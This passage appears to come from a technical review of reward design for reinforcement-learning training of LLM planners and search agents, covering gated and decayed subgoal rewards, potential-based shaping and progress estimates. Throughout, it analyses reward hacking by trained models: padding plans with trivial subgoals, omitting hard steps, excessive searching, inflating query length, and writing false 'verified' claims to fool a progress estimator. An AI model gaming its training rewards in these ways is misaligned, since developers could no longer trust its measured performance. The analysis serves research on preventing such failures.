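A developer could check the remaining plans with less work by grouping them by number of subgoals, much as Singhal and colleagues binned outputs by length, and comparing success within each group before and after training. If the reward rose mainly because the planner wrote plans with more subgoals, while success stayed the same within each group and overall, padding or over-splitting would be a likely explanation. The comparison should use the same tasks before and after training, because harder tasks may need longer plans.

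A judge that gives higher scores to thorough-looking plans could encourage the same trivial subgoals as a reward for each subgoal. To separate the causes, a developer would have to change one part of training at a time: remove the per-subgoal reward, replace the judge with a direct test of task success, or stop dividing the loss by length.

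## Rewards anchored to the task outcome

A designer can stop rewarding surplus subgoals by rewarding only the final result. Two other designs still reward subgoals. One gives the reward only if the task succeeds, and the other gives it early in training and later reduces it to zero. The table compares these designs with a simple sum of outcome and subgoal count, using the four plans for the four-fact report. S is 1 if the report is right and 0 otherwise, N is the number of completed subgoals, and each completed subgoal is worth 0.1, a large value that makes the differences easy to see.

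| Expected reward | Straightforward | Six trivial subgoals added | Each lookup split into three | One 0.7 lookup omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only: S | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0 |
| Outcome plus count: S + 0.1N | 0.663 | 1.263 | 1.463 | 0.240 |
| Count paid only on success: S × (1 + 0.1N) | 0.494 | 0.706 | 0.776 | 0 |
| Outcome plus count, with the 0.1 reduced to 0 | 0.663, later 0.353 | 1.263, later 0.353 | 1.463, later 0.353 | 0.240, later 0 |

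With the simple sum, the padding condition still applies, so both longer plans earn more than the straightforward one.

### Rewarding only the outcome

An outcome-only reward gives the planner no reason to add padding or to remove padding that is already there. If one of four rollouts succeeds, its advantage of 1.73 applies to every token in it, including those in the subgoal "re-read the user's request". In other groups the padded plan fails, and training makes the same subgoal less likely. These updates cancel on average if padding has no effect on success, but not if padding tends to come with something useful. For example, a planner might write trivial subgoals mostly in plans that also contain good checks, and training would then reinforce both.

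Slightly harmful padding can also survive. If a surplus subgoal lowers the chance of success by 1%, from 0.353 to 0.349, detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 147,000 rollouts of each plan. Training can push towards the shorter plan without passing such a test, but the push is tiny compared with the random variation between updates.

Some methods keep the outcome reward and vary the credit within a rollout. *Self-Credit* (2026) uses the model's own citations of earlier turns to weight each turn, and multiplies the rollout's advantage by that weight. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes a narrower correction in which the outcome decides whether a session succeeded and a separate process weight reduces the positive credit for messages with clear errors. Failed sessions keep their full penalty. A trivial subgoal would lose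 credit under Self-Credit only if the model didn't cite it, and under Intern-S2-Preview only if it counted as a clear error. Re-reading a request probably wouldn't count as one.

### Paying for subgoals only on success

Gating makes the subgoal reward conditional on task success. This removes the incentive to omit necessary subgoals, however hard the task, because a plan that omits one never succeeds and so receives no reward. Padding in a failed rollout also receives no reward.

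Among successful rollouts, the longer plan still earns more. However, gating makes it easier to choose a safe payment. Suppose again that each surplus subgoal makes the task fail 1% of the time. If p is the chance of success and the plan has n subgoals, the expected reward is p(1 + λn), and adding a surplus subgoal changes it to

0.99p × (1 + λ(n + 1))

The p appears in both expressions and cancels when they are compared. With the gate, padding a four-subgoal plan therefore raises the expected reward only if λ is above about 0.0105, whether the task is easy or hard. At a λ of 0.01, no amount of padding raises it. Without the gate, the threshold shrinks in proportion to the chance of success.

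That calculation uses the reward before normalization. If all the rollouts in a group succeed, the gate is open for all of them, and the longest plan gets the same large advantage as without the gate. A developer who gates a count would therefore still need to either drop the division by the standard deviation or normalize the count separately and then give it a small weight.

Gating the completion rate instead of the count would avoid the problem in the running example, since a successful rollout has completed every lookup and its rate is already 1. It would fail when a task can succeed despite a failed subgoal. For example, if the plan consults two sources for one fact and only one has it, the rate is four out of five, and adding five trivial subgoals would raise it to nine out of ten.

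*StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, rewards a model for matching the steps of a reference solution only if its answer is correct. A correct answer earns 0.25, and matching steps can add more than three times as much. The process reward therefore ranks correct answers against each other and can't make up for a wrong one. Since the steps have to match a reference, a model can't earn more just by writing more of them, although it may earn less for a valid solution that takes another route. Liu and colleagues list a similar method for code, Posterior-GRPO, which makes the process reward conditional on the result of running the program.

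The evidence that gating changes behaviour is encouraging but mostly informal. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers using tools, and rewards tool use only when the final judgement is correct. Removing this gate led to excessive searching, while rewarding only the outcome led to "lazy searching". This is close to the comparison needed for planners, but it tested rewards for tool calls rather than subgoals, and the paper doesn't claim to have eliminated reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* reports that hacking stopped after rewards for desired behaviours were made conditional on correctness, and recommends this over adjusting their weights.

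Gating has a drawback on hard tasks, because when every rollout in a group fails, the group again provides no signal. The gate in *What Broke & Why* worked partly because its measure of correctness gave partial credit, which opened the gate for a reasonable share of rollouts. For tasks where the gate would almost never open, the guide suggests training on examples first, adding partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

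### Reducing the subgoal reward during training

Reducing the weight on subgoal rewards to zero during training, as the Kimi Team did, is meant to preserve their early benefit without letting them distort plans later. However, if padding does little harm, a planner that has already learned to add it can keep doing so after the reward for it is gone.

Omission could be harder to undo. On a very hard task, a reward for the completion rate can teach the planner to leave out the lookup that usually fails. If the planner no longer writes that lookup at all when the weight reaches zero, it has no successful rollout to learn from. It can recover only if it still includes the lookup occasionally, or if training on other tasks changes how it plans.

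### The video-editing experiment

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested a decaying process reward on a model that edits film trailers. They built 797 tasks of four types from 49 films and their released trailers. The model picks shots in Content Selection, puts them in order in Narrative Sequencing, and trims them in Rough Cut. In Fine Cut, it adds dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 87 turns on Fine Cut and between 15 and 22 on the other types.

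Each rollout earned an outcome score from 0 to 1 for the finished work. In two of the training runs, another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also rated every turn as −1, 0 or 1. Finding new relevant information earned 1, as did an edit that clearly advanced the task, while routine file operations earned 0. The training code averaged three ratings for each turn, compared the result with ratings at the same turn in other rollouts of the task, and added it to the advantage:

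advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ × normalized process score

Because the code applies λ after normalizing, reducing λ does weaken the process reward.

All the runs lasted 50 updates. One rewarded only the task outcome, and another kept λ at 0.5 throughout. The decayed run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20 and reduced λ to zero by update 30. The table shows results on 81 tasks from six films not in the training data. Truncated rollouts are those that ran out of turns or tokens.

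| Training | Overall score | Content Selection | Fine Cut | Tool calls per rollout | Truncated rollouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1 |
| Decayed process weight | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2 |

With a fixed weight, the outcome reward fell after update 30 while the process reward kept rising. Late in training, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of budget before it committed to a result. Its score on Content Selection fell below the untrained model's, to about 0.478, the score it would have gotten by selecting every shot.

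The rating rules may explain why the model kept looking. A turn that found something new could earn 1, while saving the final answer might count as a routine file operation and earn 0. Repetition lowered the rating only in narrow cases, such as when the model ran exactly the same command three turns in a row and got the same result.

This behaviour is related to padding but differs from it. The model wrote no list of subgoals, and a longer rollout didn't automatically earn more, since the code compared ratings turn by turn. Many of the extra tool calls may have been useful, but the model made so many that it couldn't finish. Zhao and colleagues did not test which calls it could have skipped.

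Decaying the weight largely solved this problem. On the three shorter task types, the decayed run averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome-only run. On Fine Cut, the decayed run gained 0.141 over the untrained model, while the outcome-only run gained 0.050.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut benefits because its long rollouts mix good and bad turns, which an outcome reward treats alike. In the untrained model's Fine Cut rollouts, the rating model rated 17% of turns good and 36% bad. On the other task types, it rated at least 43% good and at most 12% bad. These ratings fit the explanation but don't test it directly.

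### How much the experiment can support

Each kind of training had only one run, and all the runs used the same random seed. The evaluation repeated every task four times, but this shows only how much a finished model's results vary. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the scores. The gap of 0.009 on the shorter tasks is too small to mean much, and it combines a gain of 0.052 on Narrative Sequencing with small losses on the other two types.

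The Fine Cut gap between the decayed and outcome-only runs is 0.092, over 26 tasks. If the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.04, a little under half the gap. The gap could therefore exceed the evaluation noise, but another training run might give a different gap. Fine Cut scores also come entirely from a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different model rated the turns, but it comes from the same family, so the two may give high scores to similar things.

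The evidence on truncation is stronger. About 143 of the fixed-weight model's 324 evaluation rollouts ran out of budget, compared with one for the outcome-only model, a difference far too large to come from sampling. The fixed and decayed runs also make a fairly clean comparison because they share their first 20 updates. However, Zhao and colleagues chose when to start the decay after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and a developer with a new task wouldn't know the right moment in advance.

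The decayed run also shows that a behavior can continue after the reward for it is gone. Twenty updates after the weight reached zero, the model still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only model. On Narrative Sequencing, it took 52.5 turns compared with 32.3 and scored higher, so the extra work may have helped. On Rough Cut, it took 54.3 turns compared with 37.7 but scored slightly lower (0.348 against 0.356), so those extra turns look more like padding, although longer training might have removed them.

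### A list of subtasks that the planner doesn't write

A designer can also keep rewarding subtasks but use a list the planner does not write. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) divide a rollout's reward over a fixed list of subtasks. They describe two rollouts of a science task that both receive a reward of 0.4. One fails to collect the right objects, while the other collects them but misreads the result. GRPO gives both the same advantage, so the second rollout gets no separate credit for collecting the objects.

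In their method, the model grades its own rollout from 1 to 5 on each subtask. The training code then divides the rollout's reward R according to the grades:

share for subtask k = R × (grade for k − 1) ÷ (sum of all the grades, each reduced by 1)

If R is 0.4 and the grades for three subtasks are 5, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.267, 0.133 and 0. The code compares each share with the group's average for the same subtask, multiplies the difference by that subtask's weight and adds up the results. It also concentrates the credit around the turn that the model identifies as decisive for the subtask.

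The shares always add up to R, so a model can't increase the total by giving itself high grades or doing more things. If a rollout earns no reward, every share is zero. But the subtask weights leave a small loophole, because the grades can change the weighted total as well as how the credit is divided. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, path planning has a weight of 0.35 and the other four subtasks have lower weights. A successful rollout with equal grades gets a weighted total of 0.20 before the comparison with the group. If the model gave itself a 5 for path planning and a 1 for everything else, the total would be 0.35. The model isn't directly rewarded for its grades, so this may not matter much in practice.

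Terzolo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks. Compared with GRPO, the best validation score rose by 11.5 percentage points (95% CI 9.8 to 13.3) on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, and by 9.8 points (95% CI 7.0 to 12.8) on FrozenLake. The differences were within noise on HotpotQA, which asks questions that need several searches, and on a set of long research tasks. They attribute this to how much performance on different subtasks varied within a group, since dividing the reward helps little when all the subtasks go well or badly together.

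These intervals cover the choice of test examples but not variation between training runs. The full method also lets the model reflect on failed rollouts and try again, which plain GRPO doesn't, so the gains don't come only from dividing the reward. The subtasks are skills, such as "hazard identification", rather than items in a plan. The experiment shows a reward can distinguish between parts of a task without counting them, but it doesn't measure whether plans became shorter.

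In the running example, a fixed list would name the four facts. Like the reference plan in *GlobalRAG*, the list would remove the reward for padding and omission, but Terzolo and colleagues use one list for a whole family of tasks instead of one for each task.

However, the list has to be complete. Suppose it leaves out the third fact, and the planner earns a separate reward for the share of listed facts that it finds. The planner can then skip the third lookup and lose only the outcome reward, which may be negligible on a hard task. Dividing the outcome reward among the listed facts is safer, because a report without the third fact earns no outcome reward. Writing the list also takes work. Terzolo and colleagues needed several attempts for each environment, and found that lists of abstract skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use" worked less well than lists that followed the stages of the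 task.

Even a fixed list of subgoals can reward an agent for skipping steps if it gives partial credit. ScienceWorld gives points for intermediate goals, and on some tasks an agent could earn them by putting an object in the right box without doing the experiment meant to identify it. Terzolo and colleagues cut the reward to a quarter of its value in such cases. They also halved it when an agent made some early progress and then stopped progressing.

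### Which dense rewards are worth keeping

Intermediate rewards can teach a model things that an outcome reward can't. Clay and colleagues also ran their competition-problem experiment without first suppressing the correct answer. The model initially solved the problem 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 10.2%, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The experiment used a single problem and an unusually good reward, but it shows how much an outcome reward can fail to teach when success is rare. The lazy searching in *OpenReward* and the small gain from outcome-only training on Fine Cut support the same conclusion. However, Zhao and colleagues cite recent work arguing that outcome rewards are enough even for long tasks if the model explores widely.

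None of this requires a reward for each subgoal the planner writes. In *S3-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching. They averaged one score for whether the answer was right and another for the share of the necessary documents the model found. Those documents are fixed in advance, so finding the same one twice adds nothing to the reward. An unnecessary search doesn't lower the reward either, so this design removes the incentive for padding without penalizing it. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) uses a similar measure at each step and rewards only the additional recall.

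Before Goel and colleagues added new training questions, their model answered 31.7% of questions correctly on the Musique benchmark. Search-R1, an earlier system with an outcome-only reward, answered 25.4% correctly. Goel and colleagues had also changed several training settings to make learning more stable, so the denser reward may explain only part of the gain.

Rewards that depend on a judge's view of the process are riskier, even when the designer writes the criteria. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards repeated attempts to fix a problem, which an agent could satisfy by running the same test command several times. In response, the paper adds automatic checks on each tool call that can only subtract reward, so extra calls can never build up credit from them.

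The task's own acceptance checks can also be run before the task ends. *ProCredit* (2026) runs them on intermediate states during training and credits any progress to the turn where it occurred. Adding the same progress only to the score of the whole rollout didn't improve performance, so the method's benefit seems to depend on crediting the specific turn that helped. A planner trained this way would earn nothing for "re-read the user's request", because the checks would give the same result before and after that step.

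## Rewards for measured progress

A reward can give feedback on every subgoal without encouraging padding if it measures how much closer the subgoal brought the task to success. ProCredit does this with the task's own acceptance checks, but many tasks have no checks that make sense halfway through, so the designer needs another estimate of progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, set out the standard theory. A potential function, written Φ, gives each state a number that estimates how close it is to success. Moving from state s to state s′ earns

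γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. Adding these payments to the task's own reward is called potential-based shaping.

### The telescoping sum

Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is the share of the four facts that the executor has found correctly. If every lookup succeeds, the potential rises from 0 to 1 in four equal steps, and the payments are

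(0.25 − 0) + (0.5 − 0.25) + (0.75 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.75) = 1 − 0

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the final potential minus the initial one, however many subgoals lie between. The subgoal "re-read the user's request" does not change Φ, so it receives no reward. If γ is below 1, it receives a small penalty, which is 0.05 when Φ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

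This works only if the potential doesn't depend on the planner's own list. The table shows the expected total reward for the four plans in the running example under three potentials, with γ = 1.

| Potential | Straightforward | Six trivial subgoals added | Each lookup split into three | One 0.7 lookup omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the four facts found | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.60 |
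| Number of completed subgoals | 3.1 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Completed subgoals ÷ subgoals in the plan | 0.775 | 0.91 | 0.925 | 0.80 |

The payments telescope in every row, but the last two rows are simply the count reward and the completion rate again.

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a potential of the second kind to train simulated robots. GPT-4o divided each task into subtasks and wrote a short program to measure progress. In the prompt, they suggest adding the number of finished subtasks to the progress on the current one, so a list of ten subtasks would offer about ten units of reward and a list of four about four. This does no harm in their system, because the robot can't change the list and GPT-4o isn't trained on the reward. A planner trained on the same reward could get more of it by writing a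 longer list.

### The potential at the end of the task

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also showed that no other kind of added reward does this in general, apart from rescaling the original reward, unless the designer knows more about the task.

For tasks that end, the guarantee also requires every final state to have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. The last shaping reward then subtracts all the potential the rollout has accumulated. In the running example, finding the four facts adds 1 in total, and handing in the report subtracts 1. Every rollout has the same shaping total, −Φ(initial state), so shaping changes only the timing of the reward.

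In group-relative training, all the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so shaping that meets the condition adds the same total to each, and subtracting the group mean removes it. This shaping therefore has no effect if the training code scores only whole rollouts.

One solution is to credit each turn with the rewards that come after it. With γ at 1, a turn that starts in state s then gets the outcome reward minus Φ(s). In a rollout that fails, a turn that started with three of the four facts gets −0.75, while the first turn gets 0, so most of the blame falls on the part of the rollout where success had looked close. A trivial subgoal gets the same credit as the subgoal after it, because both start from the same potential. (Delta, by contrast, credits a step with its own score.)

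The other solution is to give up the guarantee and keep the final potential. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the rewards for the steps in a chain of reasoning reduce to a single bonus for the final response. *Tev* (2026) makes this choice deliberately for long agent tasks. Its potential equals 1 exactly when a rollout passes the task's verifier, and any rollout that passes scores higher than any that fails. Failed rollouts receive different rewards depending on how far they got, feedback that an outcome reward lacks.

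Using the share of the four facts found as the final potential would also remove an incentive to leave out lookups. In the earlier group where three full plans each failed one lookup, the fourth plan had the highest completion rate because it left out the hardest lookup. Under this potential, all four plans earn 0.75, so every advantage is zero.

The full guarantee may not hold even for designs that use the correct formula. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, sets the potential to the outcome reward that a probe from the current state would earn. The paper calls its theory a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee, because the training code normalizes rewards across a group and the probe only approximates the value of a state.

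*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that shaping must also use the same discount as the return. Suppose training discounts each later move by 0.9, but the designer leaves the discount γ at 1 in the shaping formula. Moving from a potential of 0.5 to 0.7 and back then earns 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.02, while staying still earns nothing. With γ at 0.9 in both places, the loop and staying still for two moves both total −0.095, so the loop no longer has an advantage.

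### Paying only for gains

If a designer removes the penalty for setbacks because it seems harsh, a planner can earn reward by creating setbacks and recovering from them. Each time measured progress falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and returns to 0.5, the planner earns 0.2, so ten cycles earn 2, twice the reward for completing the task. In a household task, the planner might instruct the executor to put the cup back in the drawer and then take it out again. The full formula gives −0.2 and then 0.2, for a total of zero.

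The best-known case is a simulated bicycle that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures in reward shaping to rewards that are not differences in potential. Rewards that are differences in potential cancel out over a complete loop, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves within the loop can still earn positive rewards. A training method that credits each move only with its own reward could therefore still reinforce half of the loop.

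A safer way to avoid penalties is to reward progress only when it exceeds the best value so far. After a setback from 0.5 to 0.3, returning to 0.5 earns nothing, and reaching 0.6 earns 0.1. The total reward is the best value reached minus the initial one, so repeating steps can't raise it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* allows potentials that depend on the history, so this reward is also a difference in potential, with the best value so far as the potential. However, the rule doesn't penalize lost progress. A planner that reaches 0.8 and then overwrites the finished file keeps the reward for reaching 0.8, so the rule is best for progress that can't be lost, such as documents already found.

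Another mistake is to reward the level of progress instead of the change in it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using their progress function as the reward. The robot's reward kept rising during training, while its success rate rose at first and then fell. A robot that has reached a progress of 0.9 can receive 0.9 at every step by waiting there. A planner rewarded this way would receive 1 for every trivial subgoal it added after the fourth fact. With the difference formula, the robots reached nearly 100% success on two hard tasks where the comparison methods stayed below 15%. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the results.

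### When the plan moves to a new subgoal

Shaping becomes harder to get right if the potential depends on the current subgoal. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a language model scores how close the executor is to completing subgoal g in state s, from 0 to 1. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a constant, which the examples below set to 1. The shaping payment is

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

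The paper's central proposition is that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged however wrong the scores are.

Both terms use the old subgoal, and the paper's algorithm switches to the next subgoal, g′, only after making the payment. The next payment therefore subtracts Φ(s′, g′), although the previous one added Φ(s′, g). These no longer cancel. Adding up the formula across a switch leaves an extra

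Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)

apart from discounting. If g is finished and g′ hasn't started, this is close to 1. The paper does not include this calculation, and its proof treats the whole sum as if it telescoped.

The leftover again adds reward for each subgoal. In the running example, if the score is 1 for a completed subgoal and 0 otherwise, the straightforward plan receives an average reward of 3.1 and the padded plan receives 9.1, the same as under a count reward. Unfinished subgoals can add reward too, because the algorithm also requests new subgoals from the planner at regular intervals. Replacing a subgoal that is 80% complete with one that hasn't started leaves a reward of 0.8.

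A small example shows that the optimal policy can change. Suppose the executor can finish a task in one move for a reward of 1, but the plan begins with an unnecessary detour that delays the finish by one move. With γ at 0.9, the direct route is worth 1 and the detour 0.9. Shaping adds nothing to the direct route if the first subgoal scores 0 at the start and every potential is zero at the end. But the detour earns an extra 0.9 for completing the first subgoal, and no later penalty cancels this because the second subgoal starts at 0. With shaping, the detour is worth 1.8 and becomes the better route.

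The paper's numerical test could not have shown this because it has three states and no subgoals. The test also does not meet the condition on the final potential. With a potential of 1 in every state, the paper reports a value of 0.71 for the best policy, down from 0.90 without shaping. If the final potential were zero, the value would be −0.10. The optimal policy did not change in that test, but it could in others. There is no evidence from training either, because shaping was turned off in the paper's pilot runs to save computation.

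The repair is to use the new subgoal in the first term:

γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

Each reward then subtracts the amount that the previous one added. In the example, the detour is again worth 0.9, less than the direct route. A 2012 proof by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, cited in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, supports this version by showing that shaping can preserve optimal policies even if the potential changes over time.

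The repaired formula can still penalize the executor for completing a subgoal. If a subgoal is 90% complete, the move that finishes it takes the potential from 0.9 to 0, where the next subgoal starts, so that move receives a reward of −0.9. The total reward is still correct, but a potential for the whole task would avoid these drops.

The system should also save each score and reuse it. If a language model scores the same state as 0.6 when one reward adds the score and 0.5 when the next reward subtracts it, 0.1 is left over. This can also happen if training updates the scoring model between the two rewards. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't apply directly if the potential and the policy change together.

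### StepSearch: progress in finding documents

The clearest working example is *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching. It used 19,000 questions from Musique, each requiring several documents that the training data identifies. GPT-4o also split the questions into smaller ones and wrote reference search queries for each smaller question.

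After every search, the training code compares the three retrieved documents with each necessary document. The similarity measure is based on shared words and gives rare words more weight. Let cᵢ be the best similarity to necessary document i in this search, mᵢ the best in any earlier search, and n the number of necessary documents. The reward for the search is

(1/n) × Σ max(cᵢ − mᵢ, 0) − (share of retrieved documents that an earlier search had returned)

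The first part of the reward is the improvement over the best match so far. However many searches the model makes, these gains add up to the average best match at the end, which can't exceed 1.

Suppose a question needs two documents, and the first search matches them at 0.8 and 0.1. Its gain is the average, 0.45. If the model repeats the search, the gain is 0 and the penalty is 1. A better third search matches the second document at 0.9, for a gain of 0.4, but if one of its three documents has appeared before, a penalty of 0.33 reduces the reward to 0.07. With two repeated documents, the reward would be −0.27, even though the search found a document the question needs. A search for something new but irrelevant gets a reward of about 0, so the reward doesn't discourage this kind of padding.

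The last token of each search receives this reward. At the end of the rollout, the model also earns a reward for its answer and another for how well its queries match the reference queries. The query reward counts only the best match for each smaller question, so extra queries can't keep adding to it. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for searches in a conversation, basing the reward only on the query whose results best cover the answer.

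Wang and colleagues trained with PPO and compared their method with versions of PPO and GRPO that rewarded only the final answer. They tested the models on Musique and three other sets of questions that need several searches. With their method, the 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 36.2% of questions exactly right across the four sets, compared with 32.2% for answer-only PPO and 30.5% for GRPO. The smaller model averaged 29.4% with their method, about 18% with answer-only PPO and 21.3% with GRPO. Their method also used fewer rounds of searching and produced shorter outputs, whereas a count reward would encourage more searching and longer outputs.

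The lead over Search-R1 was 10 percentage points for the smaller model (29.4% against 19.4%) but only 0.7 points for the larger one. Search-R1 was trained on about nine times as many questions, though without the extra annotations.

The ablations are less informative than they could be because Wang and colleagues removed parts of the reward from the larger model but added parts to the smaller one. The table gives the average of the paper's separate accuracy scores on the same four benchmarks. The larger model kept the query reward in all these runs.

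| Search rewards used | 7 billion parameters, with query reward (%) | 3 billion parameters, without query reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.4 | 18.0 |
| Repetition penalty only | 34.0 | 19.0 |
| Information gain only | 31.5 | 29.8 |
| Both | 36.2 | 30.0 |

For the smaller model, the information gain accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the penalty added almost nothing. For the larger model, the information gain did not help without the penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't improve searching by itself but makes the information gain more effective, which fits the larger model's results better than the smaller one's. They report no measure of variation between training runs, so a difference of one or two points may be chance.

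StepSearch rewards searches rather than subgoals, and it needs a list of the right documents. But it shows that feedback on every step can improve accuracy without making rollouts longer.

### IG-Search: gains that shrink with each search

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by how much the retrieved documents raise the model's confidence in the correct answer, so it doesn't need a list of documents. For each search, the training code calculates the log-probability of that answer given the real documents, then subtracts the average log-probability given three sets of documents from other questions. Both calculations include all earlier searches, so the difference is meant to capture what the latest search added.

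The gains shrink with each successive search. On questions that need one search, the first search gained 1.18 on average and the second 0.24. On questions that need several, the first three gained 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31. The first search also gained the most at the very start of training, so the reward alone didn't produce the pattern.

The model averaged 1.3 searches on the simpler questions and 2.4 on the harder ones, while AutoRefine, an earlier system that scores only whole rollouts, averaged 2.0 and 2.3. Over three training runs of each system, the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 43.0%, compared with 40.5% for AutoRefine. These results suggest that rewarding progress can reduce unnecessary searches while keeping useful ones.

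However, these gains don't telescope, because each search is compared with random documents rather than with what the model knew before the search. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the first search retrieves the correct answer and gains 1.52. The second only confirms it, but still gains 0.74, because random documents in its place would have lowered the model's confidence. Repeated confirmation could therefore keep earning reward, up to the limit of five searches. The averages don't suggest that the model exploited this on simple questions. A filter that sets gains below 0.5 to zero probably helped prevent it.

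Comparing confidence before and after each turn would restore the telescoping sum. Liang and colleagues note that an earlier method, IGPO, does this, but object that the comparison mixes the effects of the search and the model's reasoning in the same turn.

The experiments exposed two other ways to exploit the reward. One was to write longer queries. The training code splits each search's bonus equally among the tokens of its query. Without that division, the model wrote abnormally long queries to collect a larger total, and accuracy fell to 40.8%. The other was to search less. Some searches retrieve documents that lower the model's confidence, and Liang and colleagues normally count only a tenth of that loss. When they counted all of it, the average number of searches fell steadily towards one per rollout, compared with about 1.85 in the normal version. Accuracy fell to 39.1%, lower than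 the 40.3% for a version without the bonus.

A sensible search could still get a negative score. For a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed, a reasonable query scored −0.24 because the retrieved text also mentioned 1887, when construction began. A planner that received full penalties for such noise might learn to leave out uncertain but necessary subgoals.

### Estimating the chance of success

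A more general measure of progress is the chance of eventually succeeding. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues (2024) argued that the reward for a step in mathematical reasoning should be the change in the probability of reaching a correct answer, which they estimated with a trained model. They reported that reinforcement learning with these rewards needed five to six times fewer samples and was over 6% more accurate than with a reward model that scored only the final answer. These results come from an earlier generation of models and from reasoning steps, not plans.

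In the running example, the chance of success starts at 0.353 and rises to 0.392, 0.56, 0.8 and 1 as the executor finds each fact. The first lookup earns 0.039, while the third earns 0.24. A failed lookup reduces the chance to zero, so failing the third earns −0.56. Re-reading the request leaves the chance unchanged and earns nothing.

If the estimates are accurate and describe the planner's current behaviour, the average reward for each lookup is zero. For the first lookup, the average is 0.9 × 0.039 − 0.1 × 0.353, which is zero apart from rounding. The rewards only distinguish outcomes that were better than expected from those that were worse. Setlur and colleagues instead used a separate "prover" model to measure whether a step would help a different solver finish.

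### Errors in the estimate

The main objection to progress rewards is that a planner can learn to raise the estimate without making progress. Suppose the estimator reads the plan's working notes, and the planner adds a subgoal to write "all four facts verified". If this raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, the planner earns 0.4 for no useful work. Because the rewards form a telescoping sum, it can't earn the same 0.4 repeatedly, but a single gain can be enough to reinforce the subgoal on a task that the planner nearly always fails. Such errors are realistic, since Cheng and colleagues' process reward model gave high scores to irrelevant endings such as "Happy Birthday".

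A final potential of zero would cancel the 0.4. Using the task's verifier to set the final potential, as *Tev* does for success, would at least prevent a false claim from scoring higher than a genuine success. Neither change would help much if training credits each turn only with its own gain, because the turn that misled the estimator would keep its reward and a later turn would receive the penalty.

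Estimates can also be wrong when nobody is exploiting them. In one progress function that GPT-4o wrote for Zhang and colleagues, progress approaches 3 as the robot brings an object to its goal, then drops to 1 on arrival. Finishing the task therefore lowers the reward by about 2, before the success bonus. Under the guarantee, this barely affects the optimal policy, though it could still slow learning. With a discount of 0.99 and a rollout that continues for 500 steps, the final potential counts for less than 1% of its value.

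The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* acknowledges that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Developers often train language-model planners for only a few hundred updates, so a bad potential could affect the plans the trained planners produce, even if unlimited training would correct them.

Useful exploration poses a different problem because it may show no immediate progress. Suppose a cup is equally likely to be in any of four cabinets, and the executor has time to open two. The chance of success is 0.5. Three times out of four, the first cabinet is empty and the chance drops to 0.33, so a necessary search receives a reward of −0.17. Otherwise, the search finds the cup and receives 0.5, which makes the average reward zero. A trivial subgoal that uses up the time for one cabinet lowers the chance to 0.25, so it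 always receives −0.25.

An accurate estimate would therefore give the search a higher reward than the padding on average, but training might need many rollouts to detect the difference. A cruder measure, such as the number of objects found, would give no reward for searching an empty cabinet or adding a trivial subgoal. The planner would then have to learn the value of searching from the outcome reward.

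## Step budgets, step costs and redundancy penalties

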